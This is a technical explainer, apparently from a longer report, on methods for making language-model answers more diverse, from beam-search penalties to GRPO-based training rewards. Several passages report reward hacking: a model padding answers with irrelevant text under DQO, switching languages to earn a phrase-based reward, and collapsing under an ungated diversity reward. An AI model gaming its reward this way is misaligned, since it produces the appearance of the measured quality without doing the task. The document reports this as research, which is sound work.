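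The penalty never applies to the first group, so the result is at least as good as ordinary beam search with that group's share of the candidates. This protection also limits what the method does for pluralism. Diverse Beam Search involves no random draw, so two users who send the same prompt get the same list. If the application shows only the most likely answer, that answer will often come from the first group, and both users will then read the text they would have read without a penalty. Users see a difference only if the application shows them the whole list or gives different people different answers from it.

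### Selecting from a finished pool

In another approach, the developer samples many complete answers without changing how they are generated, then selects a varied few. Because the answers are complete, the developer can compare them by stance or entailment, which is hardly feasible when only three words have been generated.

Maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search, builds the selection one answer at a time. The first choice is the answer with the highest quality. After that, with a weight between 0 and 1, each remaining answer scores:

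*weight × quality − (1 − weight) × similarity to the nearest answer already chosen*

Dividing this by the weight gives the general formula for a diversity penalty, with a strength of (1 − weight) ÷ weight. In the earlier car example, the fee won at strengths from 0.4 to 1, which correspond to weights from about 0.71 down to 0.5.

The formula penalises similarity to the nearest selected answer, which detects copies better than average similarity does. Suppose the selection already holds nine arguments for closing the centre and one for the fee, and that any two answers with different positions have a similarity of 0.70. A second copy of the fee argument has an average similarity of 0.73 to the ten selected answers, while an argument for leaving the centre open has 0.70. With a penalty based on the average, the copy could be selected over the new position if its quality were slightly higher.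 With a penalty based on the nearest answer, the copy's similarity is 1 and the new position's is still 0.70.

A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. It is a probability distribution over sets, in which varied sets of good answers are the likeliest. Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021), in *Determinantal Beam Search*, use this form:

*score of a set = log det(D + w × K)*

D is a table with the quality of each answer on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, K is the table of similarities between answers, and w sets the strength. The determinant, det, is a single number calculated from a square table. For two answers with qualities *a* and *b* and similarity *s*, where each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, it comes to:

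*det = (a + w)(b + w) − (w × s)²*

The score subtracts a term for similarity, so near-copies lower it. Suppose a pool has two arguments for closing the centre, each with quality 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and one argument for the fee, with quality 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to both. At w = 1, the two closing arguments together score 2.71 before the logarithm, while either one paired with the fee argument scores 2.93. The order reverses below about w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, the two closing arguments score 1.73 and the mixed pair scores 1.70.

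With three or more answers, the determinant also accounts for combinations of answers. If K comes from embeddings, an answer whose embedding blends those of two chosen answers adds little, even when it isn't especially close to either. Maximal marginal relevance would still allow such an answer. The determinant may therefore penalize a balanced reply that meets the Overton standard. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large pools, so programs usually add answers greedily, one at a time, as maximal marginal relevance does.

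A selection rule can only choose views that are in the pool. If one answer in a hundred supports the fee on average, a pool of 100 answers will contain no such answer 37 percent of the time. If one in a thousand does, the pool will contain none 90 percent of the time. Experiments would have to show whether a higher temperature adds more of the views that people actually hold.

### Using determinants at every word

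Meister and colleagues apply the determinant during generation rather than to a finished pool. At each step of beam search, their program gathers all possible extensions and uses an approximate method to find the highest-scoring set. The quality in D is the probability of the partial answer. The similarity in K comes from a string kernel, which counts the word sequences that two texts share and gives less weight to sequences interrupted by other words. When w is zero, the method is ordinary beam search.

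Unlike Diverse Beam Search, the determinantal version can't return a set that contains the same text twice. When λ is too small, the groups in Diverse Beam Search all converge on the same answer. Meister and colleagues illustrate the difference with a German sentence meaning "But telling the truth is not a crime". At a strength of 0.4, Diverse Beam Search returned the same translation four times in a list of five. The determinantal version returned five different translations, including "But telling the truth isn't a crime" and "However, telling the truth is not a crime".

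For a translator those are useful alternatives, but as a response set on a contested question they would be five statements of one view.

The measured gains in diversity were modest. On German-to-English translation with sets of 20 translations, Meister and colleagues compared each method at its most varied setting that kept quality near the best. Distinct-n, averaged over lengths of one to four words, was 0.19 for the determinantal method, 0.16 for Diverse Beam Search and 0.16 for ordinary beam search at an adjusted temperature. Their median BLEU scores were 26.2, 26.5 and 26.2, respectively. From English to French, the determinantal method scored 0.18, the same as stochastic beam search, which adds randomness and has no similarity term.

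### The 2019 comparison of decoding methods

Researchers who propose a decoding method tend to compare it with few others. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) compares many methods on the same two tasks. For dialogue, a recurrent network trained on film subtitles used each method to write ten replies to each of 100 film lines. Three crowdworkers gave each reply yes-or-no ratings for fluency, adequacy and interestingness, which produced 3,000 judgments per method. For image captioning, the study used 5,000 pictures and an automatic score.

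The study also included pool selection, in which the model produced 100 answers and a program grouped their embeddings into clusters and picked ten from across the clusters. The table below gives the dialogue results for the main approaches, and its middle columns show the share of positive judgments.

| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
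| Beam search with Hamming penalty, λ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Random sampling, ten likeliest words only | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Beam search for 100, then clustering | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Random sampling for 100, then clustering | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The Hamming penalty made the replies less varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.37 compared with 0.45 for beam search without it. On image captions it made almost no difference (0.27 with the penalty and 0.26 without). These results should be held against the penalty only with some caution, because Ippolito and colleagues took each method's settings from its original publication and did not tune them for these tasks. They also describe the penalty as comparing each candidate with the partial answers kept at the previous step, and they don't mention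 groups, so they may not have tested quite the same algorithm that Vijayakumar and colleagues proposed.

Generating 100 answers with beam search and then clustering them did much better, raising distinct-2 from 0.45 to 0.70 while barely changing the human ratings. Random sampling gave the most variety, but its answers were much less fluent and adequate. Because very wide beam searches take a lot of compute, Ippolito and colleagues recommend sampling a large pool at random and then filtering it.

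The filter discards any cluster with two answers or fewer, because small clusters often held ungrammatical or otherwise poor text. This rule could also remove minority perspectives. A view that makes up 1 percent of the model's answers appears at most twice in 92 percent of pools of 100 answers, so if the clusters matched views, the filter would nearly always exclude it. Anyone who reuses the method for pluralism should check the quality of small clusters separately and keep the good ones.

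Using more distinct phrases did not make the replies more interesting to people. Replies written by screenwriters counted as interesting 64 percent of the time, and no method in the table exceeded 39 percent. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that the diversity statistics do not capture what people find interesting.

These performance results are out of date. The dialogue model had four layers in each half and often produced some version of "I don't know what to say." Current models write fluently at settings that would have ruined its output, and Ippolito and colleagues hoped that diversity would reduce quality less as models improved. The translation tests by Meister and colleagues are two years newer but also predate today's chatbots. Anyone relying on the ranking of methods should first retest it on the model in question. The design used by Ippolito and colleagues, with the same prompts,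 the same number of answers and human ratings for every method, is still worth copying.

### What current services accept

People who use a leading model through its provider can't apply many of these methods. OpenAI's reference still lists the frequency and presence penalties, which range from −2 to 2, but warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

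The randomness settings are largely gone from the top models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must also remove these settings for other models in the family unless they switch reasoning off, which they cannot do with Astra. The November changelog entry for GPT-6.2 does not announce the settings' return.

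It is less clear whether the two repetition penalties work on these models, because the GPT-6 guide does not list them among the unsupported settings. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed both penalties as unsupported with reasoning models in 2025. NVIDIA notes in the documentation for its safety software that some OpenAI reasoning models accept the presence penalty and others do not. A practical way to check is to send a trial request to the exact model and see whether it returns an error.

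Other providers have made similar changes. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature, top-p and presence penalty of its model kimi-k2.6. The presence penalty is set to zero, while users of its older models can change it. Kimi-k2.6 returns one answer per request, whereas the older models could return up to five. Newer OpenAI models reject any request that specifies the number of answers, even if that number is one.

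The sibling-rank penalty, Diverse Beam Search and determinantal beam search need more than a setting because they adjust the scores of many partial answers at every word, which requires the next-word probabilities each time. Developers can't use them through a service that returns no log probabilities, but can use them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the software supports them or the developer adds the code. Open software also tends to keep the simpler settings. For example, OpenResponses' *Create response endpoint*, which sets out the request format for a program that runs such models, includes both repetition penalties and min-p.

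Selection from a finished pool needs only text, so it works with any of these services. The developer sends the same prompt in separate requests, collects the answers and selects from them using maximal marginal relevance or a determinant, which an ordinary computer can handle. A pool of 100 costs about 100 times as much to generate as one answer. When log probabilities are unavailable, the quality score has to come from a reward model or another judge. If the provider fixes the temperature, the developer can't raise it to widen the pool and has to vary the prompt instead, for example by requesting several views.

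## Rewarding difference during training

Selecting varied answers from a pool doesn't change the model, so the developer has to generate a new pool for every request. A developer who can retrain the model can instead include the diversity term in training, which changes how likely each answer is. Someone who asks only once then has a better chance of getting a less common answer.

The designs below reward an answer for being rare or for differing from other answers to the same prompt. Some other methods, such as Soft Preference Learning, adjust the model's overall randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes Soft Preference Learning as separating entropy from the KL term.

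### Scoring answers in groups

Most of these designs build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. Earlier algorithms trained a second large model, the critic, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. For each prompt, the program samples several answers from the current model, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. The program then calculates:

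*advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An answer stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, for example by 20 percent, which keeps updates small. GRPO also keeps the KL term.

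Suppose a model writes four replies to the car question. Three argue for closing the centre and get a reward of 0.90 each, and one argues for the fee and gets 0.80. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each reply for closing the centre has an advantage of +0.58 and the reply for the fee has −1.73. Training makes the argument for the fee less likely even though it scored almost as well. If its reward were 0.89, its advantage would still be −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the gap's size.

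Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* that adding a group's diversity score to every answer's reward has no effect under GRPO. If all four answers receive a bonus of 0.3, the group average also rises by 0.3 and every advantage stays the same.

The bonus therefore has to differ between answers in a group. One common choice is leave-one-out credit, the amount by which the group's diversity would fall if a given answer were removed. *SetPO* (2026) proves that, for its measure of diversity, this credit falls whenever an answer becomes more similar to any other answer in the group.

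*Poly-EPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives every answer in a set the same credit. This works because the program compares the set's score with a baseline for whole sets, not with the other answers in the set. The drawback is that a near-copy gets as much credit as the answer that made the set varied.

### DivPO: rare good answers against common poor ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the reward as it is and change which answers the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Training reduces this loss:

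*loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))*

An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

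DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO selects pairs in three steps:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the score range in a chosen set and answers near the bottom in a rejected set. A threshold, ρ, sets how much of the range each set covers.
3. Pair the most unusual answer in the chosen set with the most typical answer in the rejected set.

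Suppose the scores run from 0.20 to 1.00. With ρ at 25 percent, the chosen set includes every answer that scores at least 0.80, so an argument for the fee that scores exactly 0.80 can be picked if it is the rarest. With ρ at 20 percent, the cutoff is 0.84 and the fee argument cannot be picked. With ρ at 0, DivPO is the same as DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, infrequent words, and the judgment of another language model. The first doesn't compare the texts with one another.

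The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in their first test asked it 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. On average, 24 percent of the original model's values were unique. This fell to 9 percent after training with a version of DPO that samples new answers throughout training, and rose to 54 percent with a version of DivPO that also does this and uses word frequency to measure rarity. Reward-model scores were almost identical. But the test provides little evidence about balancing quality and rarity, because the program treated all correctly formatted answers as equally good when it selected pairs by rarity.

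In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO produced 74.6 percent more unique words than DPO, and quality was 6.4 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists contained 31 different words after DPO and 58 after DivPO. When the original Llama model expanded such lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO lists had only 15 percent more unique words than those based on DPO lists.

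These tests count names and words, and a story can have an unusual cast and vocabulary without taking an unusual view of anything.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, also use the model's own probabilities, but they build the reward into GRPO. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof automatically. The program ranks the answers in a group of size *G* from the most likely, at rank 0, to the least likely, and then calculates:

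*reward = correctness × (1 − β × (G − rank) ÷ G)*

Correctness is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, so an invalid proof earns nothing, however unusual it is. He and colleagues used groups of 32 and set β to 0.25, so a valid proof earns 0.75 if it is the most likely in its group and about 0.99 if it is the least likely. The program also skips groups in which the proofs are all valid or all invalid, so rarity alone never causes an update.

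Their reason for the bonus is a pattern they call rank bias. Ordinary GRPO often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never did so for the rarest ones. The consequences show up when a model can try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts, known as pass@N, is:

*pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

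When *p* is 1 in 512, pass@512 is 63 percent, and raising *p* by a fifth lifts it to 70 percent. When *p* is one half, the same relative increase makes no visible difference, because success within 512 attempts is already practically certain.

In one pass through 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward 8,023. GRPO with two updates on each batch and no unlikeliness reward solved 8,008. Both variants also had a stronger KL term than ordinary GRPO, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the unlikeliness reward. The best version combined the reward with the extra update and solved 8,065. On 200 theorems outside the training set, the reward improved success when the model had many attempts but lowered it slightly when the model had only one or two.

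The method relies on a perfect checker, which does not exist for contested questions. Low probability is also a poor guide to the view an answer expresses. An oddly worded argument for closing the centre could be less likely than a plain argument for the fee, and would then receive the larger bonus.

### DARLING: quality multiplied by difference

Comparing the meaning of answers is a more direct approach. DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The classifier learned from pairs that people had labelled. Each answer in a GRPO group then receives:

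*diversity = number of other answers not equivalent to it ÷ (group size − 1)*

*reward = quality × diversity*

Li and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it magnifies noise when a reward model gives similar answers slightly different scores.

Suppose a group contains eight replies to the car question and the classifier sorts them by position.

| Reply | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage on quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
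|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre (six replies, each) | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.26 | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Leave it open (one reply) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.03 | +0.45 |
| Charge a fee (one reply) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Both advantage columns omit the division by the standard deviation. Training on quality alone would favour closing the centre, while training with DARLING favours the other two positions.

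This depends on what the classifier counts as equivalent. If the six closing arguments give different reasons and the classifier treats them all as distinct, every reply has a diversity of 1 and the fee argument again receives the lowest reward. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the trained model recommends the same wallet shop twice, and they call the two answers meaningfully distinct because the explanations differ.

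Multiplying by quality reduces the reward for an unusual but poor answer, though not always by enough. For example, seven of eight replies might argue for closing the centre, each with quality 0.90, while the eighth is an off-topic history of parking meters with quality 0.30. The seven arguments would each receive a reward of 0.13 and the history would receive 0.30, so training would make the history more likely.

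Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares the model's answers with a reference model's. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test that asks for several answers to prompts such as a request for a shop recommendation.

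| Version | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 45.6 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

At this size, DARLING mainly prevented the loss of diversity that GRPO caused. With the 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the count from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO reduced it to 2.31. However, the diversity scores partly favour DARLING because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The test therefore counts much the same kind of difference that the training rewarded.

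Li and colleagues also varied parts of the method. Adding quality and diversity, after putting them on a common scale, gave 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2 percent, close to the result for multiplying them. Restoring the division by the standard deviation cut the number of distinct answers to 3.35. When they replaced the classifier with the share of an answer's four-word phrases that appear in no other answer, the win rate was 53.8 percent but the count was only 3.59.

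The phrase-based reward did more damage in competition mathematics. The model often earned it by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for GRPO without a diversity term. DARLING, using a classifier trained on mathematical solutions, reached 26.9 percent and raised pass@128 from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. In these tests, variety helped because it gave the model more chances to reach the one correct answer. The tests did not examine whether the model would give more of the reasonable answers to a question about values, which may have several.

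### Average distance and nearest-neighbour distance

The diversity score in DARLING is an average distance in which each pair of answers counts as either 0 or 1. A method called DGRPO in *Creative Priming* (2026) also multiplies quality by diversity, but uses the average cosine distance between embeddings, which needs no specially trained classifier. The general formula is:

*average distance = sum of distances to the other answers ÷ (group size − 1)*

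The alternative is to use only the closest answer:

*nearest-neighbour distance = smallest distance to any other answer*

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses the nearest-neighbour version in its method, MoDA, so that one outlier cannot dominate the diversity score of a group whose other members are alike. For example, if a group of six contains five near-copies, each 0.05 from the others, and one outlier that is 0.90 from all of them, each near-copy's nearest neighbour is still only 0.05 away.

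| Answer | Average distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy (five answers, each) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Outlier | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean for the group | 0.33 | 0.19 |

If the sixth answer were another near-copy, every distance would be 0.05. Replacing it with an outlier more than quadruples the average distance for each of the other five, even though those five are as alike as before. Their nearest-neighbour distances stay at 0.05.

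For training, though, the comparison within the group matters more than the group's mean. If diversity were the whole reward, GRPO would calculate an advantage of −0.45 for each near-copy and +2.24 for the outlier from either column. The results match because the five near-copies are tied and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The choice of column matters more when a group contains several clusters.

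Suppose four replies argue for closing the centre in different ways, and two nearly identical replies argue for the fee. The closure replies are 0.30 from each other, the fee replies are 0.05 from each other, and the two groups are 0.90 apart. The fee replies score higher on average distance to the other replies, at 0.73 against 0.54. They score lower on distance to the nearest neighbour, at 0.05 against 0.30, so if all six replies were equal in quality, training on that measure would make both fee replies less likely. The nearest-neighbour rule prevents copies from sharing a large reward, but it can also penalise an uncommon view for appearing twice in similar words.

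### DQO: rewarding the determinant

*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) described the problem with average distance before researchers applied these rewards to chatbots. The paper was about training groups of software agents to behave differently from one another. The agents could form a few tight clusters, and moving the clusters further apart would raise the average distance even if the agents within each cluster stayed just as alike. The determinant of the similarity table avoids this, because it falls towards zero when a group contains near-copies.

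In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) apply the determinant to language models. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), gives a group of answers this score:

*group score = sum of rewards + α × log det(L + I)*

L is the table of similarities between the answers' embeddings, α sets the strength, and I is the identity matrix. Without I, two identical embeddings in a group would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

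*Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as assigning the same reward to every answer in a group. This fits the first objective that Chen and colleagues write down, but their practical algorithm uses leave-one-out credit:

*credit = answer's reward + α × log(det(L + I) ÷ det(L + I without that answer))*

In the earlier determinant example, two answers make very similar arguments for closing the centre, and a third, of slightly lower quality, argues for the fee. The diversity part of the credit is 0.39 for each closing argument and 0.51 for the fee argument. The fee argument receives the most total credit once α exceeds about 0.8.

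Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with average distance by training models to recommend a city to visit and then asking each model 100 times. The effective numbers in the last column come from the entropy-based calculation behind the Vendi score, with every city counted as its own category.

| Training reward | Recommendations | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
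| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, eight others 14 | 4.6 |

With average distance, two cities received 85 percent of the recommendations, which is the clustering that Parker-Holder and colleagues described. The determinant spread the recommendations more widely, but the top two cities still received 67 percent. These results come from a single prompt with an easily counted answer.

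The broader tests used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and usually four answers per prompt. On general instructions, DQO raised the average reward from 5.65 to 5.92 and distinct-4, the share of distinct four-word phrases, from 0.64 to 0.69. Distinct-4 measures variety of wording. On school mathematics problems, DQO raised it from 0.32 to 0.42 and pass@10 from 87.9 to 91.2 percent, while single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same. The unlikeliness reward raised distinct-4 to 0.86 on the same problems, but pass@10 fell to 80.4 percent. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge diversity. It favored DQO, and human raters in a small study of 18 prompts mostly agreed.

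DQO was vulnerable to reward hacking when the quality score depended only on a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem first and then add random or irrelevant text to make its answers differ. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. This change would not help with contested questions if the reward model scores the majority's answer higher.

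More recent work casts doubt on using embeddings to measure how different solutions are. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tests whether distance measures place two solutions to a mathematics problem further apart when they take different approaches. Cosine distance did worst on solutions from each of the three models, while a simple comparison of shared phrases did best for two of them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that DQO substantially increased the randomness of a model's output during mathematics training without a corresponding improvement in reasoning.

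### Letting developers define the difference

Fu and colleagues ask the developer to specify which property should vary, rather than relying on a general measure of meaning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do tasks in a simulated household and recorded the locations it visited on each attempt. Each attempt earned credit for how much its locations differed, on average, from those of the other attempts. The program standardised this credit within the group, multiplied it by a strength setting, and added it to the usual advantage.

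At a strength of 0.3, the diversity of routes among successful attempts rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6 to 90.5 percent. Applying a presence penalty of 0.5 to the original model, without retraining, raised route diversity only to 0.090. In a separate test at a strength of 0.5, Fu and colleagues blocked locations that the model would normally use. The retrained model completed 85.4 percent of these tasks, compared with 77.9 percent for the original, because the added variety gave it another way to finish them.

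For a contested question, the recorded property could be each answer's stance. Two arguments for closing the centre would then count as the same even if they were worded differently, and an argument for the fee would earn credit even if its wording was close to theirs. Fu and colleagues did not test this. It would require reliable stance labels, because errors like those Nie and colleagues found when models counted views would carry over into the reward.

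## Setting the strength without losing quality

Most of the methods described so far have a strength setting, which determines how much quality the developer will give up for more difference. In the earlier example with the history of parking meters, only strengths between 0.4 and 1 favoured the fee. The width of this useful range depends on how the developer combines the scores for quality and difference.

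### Adding, multiplying and gating

Suppose a model writes four answers to the car question. A judge, usually a reward model, scores the quality of each answer, and an embedding model measures its distance from the others. The last four columns show each answer's score under different rules, with the highest in bold.

| Answer | Quality | Distance | Sum, strength 1 | Sum, strength 2 | Product | Gated sum, strength 2 |
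|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for closing the centre | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| B: also argues for closing it | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.085 | 1.05 |
| C: argues well for the fee | 0.80 | 0.30 | **1.10** | 1.40 | **0.24** | **1.40** |
| D: off topic, in another language | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | **1.80** | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The sum is quality plus strength times distance. At strength 1 the argument for the fee wins, but at strength 2 the off-topic answer does. The turning points follow from a simple formula:

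*strength at which a more distant answer overtakes a better one = difference in quality ÷ difference in distance*

The fee argument outscores answer A once the strength exceeds 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 0.5, and the off-topic answer outscores the fee argument once the strength exceeds 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or 1.2. Addition therefore picks the fee argument only at strengths between 0.5 and 1.2.

Multiplying quality by distance puts the fee argument back ahead of the off-topic answer. It needs no strength setting, because doubling every distance doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. The off-topic answer can still win if the developer gives distance more weight with an exponent. With distance squared, it scores 0.128 and the fee argument scores 0.072. Even without the exponent, training would make the off-topic answer slightly more common, because its product of 0.16 is above the group's average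 of 0.144.

A quality gate counts distance only for answers with quality above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the table. The off-topic answer then gets no credit for being different, and the fee argument scores highest at any strength above 0.5. The strength still matters among answers that pass the gate. A mediocre answer with quality 0.51 and distance 0.35 would outscore the fee argument at strengths above 5.8.

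Another safeguard is to cap the diversity reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses a cap and also restricts the reward to correct answers. The paper's reason is that on hard problems a model can earn a reward much more easily for being different than for being right. In the example, if the distance that counts toward the reward is capped at 0.3, the off-topic answer scores only 0.80 at strength 2, and the fee argument wins even without a gate.

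### Putting the two scores on one scale

The same penalty strength can have different effects in different setups, because reward models use different scales and the spread of distances between outputs depends on the encoder. When Li and colleagues put quality and diversity on a common scale in their DARLING experiments, adding them worked almost as well as multiplying them.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) reports a similar result for competition mathematics. Its method, GCPO, ties the credit for covering different solutions to their correctness, and the trained model solved 49.0 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 48.2 percent when a simple diversity bonus was added instead. Removing the link between quality and diversity lowered the score to 43.6 percent, although another model still judged the solutions to be fairly diverse. Adding a diversity bonus can therefore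 work if the bonus is suitably scaled.

The range of the diversity score also matters. Chen and colleagues found that, without the identity matrix in their determinant score, training worked only with a carefully chosen strength. Adding the matrix keeps each answer's diversity credit between 0 and ln(n + 1), where n is the group size. For four answers the maximum is 1.61, so at a strength of 0.5, diversity can't make up for a quality gap of more than about 0.8. A developer can therefore set the strength by dividing the largest quality loss they would accept by the maximum credit.

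GRPO adds a complication, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses this reward:

*reward = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity*

If every answer in a group is equally accurate, the accuracy term cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor of 1 − δ, so diversity alone determines the update, and a diversity weight of 0.01 has the same effect on that group as 0.5. A low strength is therefore not always cautious, especially on prompts where the judge gives every answer the same score. Leaving out the division, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this.

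### How MoDA sets its gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduced MoDA in September 2026. The method combines a gate with an unusually high strength, and trains one model to answer in six roles. The system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, contains only a label such as "You are role 1". The model answers each training prompt once in each role, and the program compares each answer with the most similar of the other five. After training, a developer can use the labels to get a varied set of answers ("diverse mode") or omit them to get a single ordinary answer ("standard mode").

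Each answer receives:

*reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × nearest-neighbour distance − penalties*

The distance is half the usual cosine distance, so an answer whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.9 gets 5 points for diversity if it passes the gate.

The threshold for passing varies by prompt. Before training begins, the original model writes five answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The program then calculates:

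*threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)*

The gate is 1 for answers that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose the five scores are 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 5), or 4.5, so a new answer can score below the original model's average of 5 and still get full credit for being different.

Quality also has its own reward, whether or not an answer passes:

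*quality reward = μ × tanh((score − threshold) ÷ σ)*

*σ = γ × (average score − lowest score + a small constant)*

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The parameter μ sets the size of the reward, and γ sets how quickly it levels off. Answers below the threshold lose points, and answers far above it gain little from scoring higher.

The penalties discourage superficial ways of making answers differ. A length penalty with a weight of 0.01 applies to answers of more than 512 tokens, and another with a weight of 0.1 applies to answers in the wrong language. A third covers formatting faults and answers that mention their role label. The language penalty was too weak for GLM-4-9B, an open model that often switched languages during training. The researchers raised that penalty's weight to 100 according to the paper's text, or to 10 according to its table of settings.

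### What happened without the gate

The researchers also trained versions of MoDA with simpler rewards, all starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. The accuracy columns below show the average percentage of correct answers on seven tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reading, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Diversity is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

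| Reward | Accuracy, standard mode | Accuracy, diverse mode | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, role labels only | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
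| MoDA, weight 100 with gate | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

With diversity as the only reward, accuracy in diverse mode fell to 10.7 percent. Added weights of 10 and 100 lowered it even further. Random guessing would get about half the answers right on the yes-or-no test and a quarter on each of the four-option tests, so an average near 5 percent suggests that the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. In standard mode, without role labels, the same models seemed unharmed, so a developer who tested only single, ordinary answers would have missed the damage.

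With the gate, MoDA could use a weight of 100 without this collapse. Its advantage over simple addition at weight 1 was much smaller: 3.6 points of accuracy in diverse mode and 0.05 in diversity. The researchers didn't test simple addition at any weight between 1 and 10, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have come closer to MoDA. These versions were trained for only two passes through the data. In the main experiment, which used four, MoDA reached a diversity of 0.482.

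### Retests on the same base model

The same researchers retrained Qwen3-8B with two rival methods, DARLING and DivPO. They ran DARLING once on MoDA's training prompts and once with DARLING's original recipe. In the results below, "thinking" was off, so the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. The accuracy figures come from standard mode and the diversity figures from diverse mode. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

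| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Average of seven tests | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 62.9 | 0.132 |
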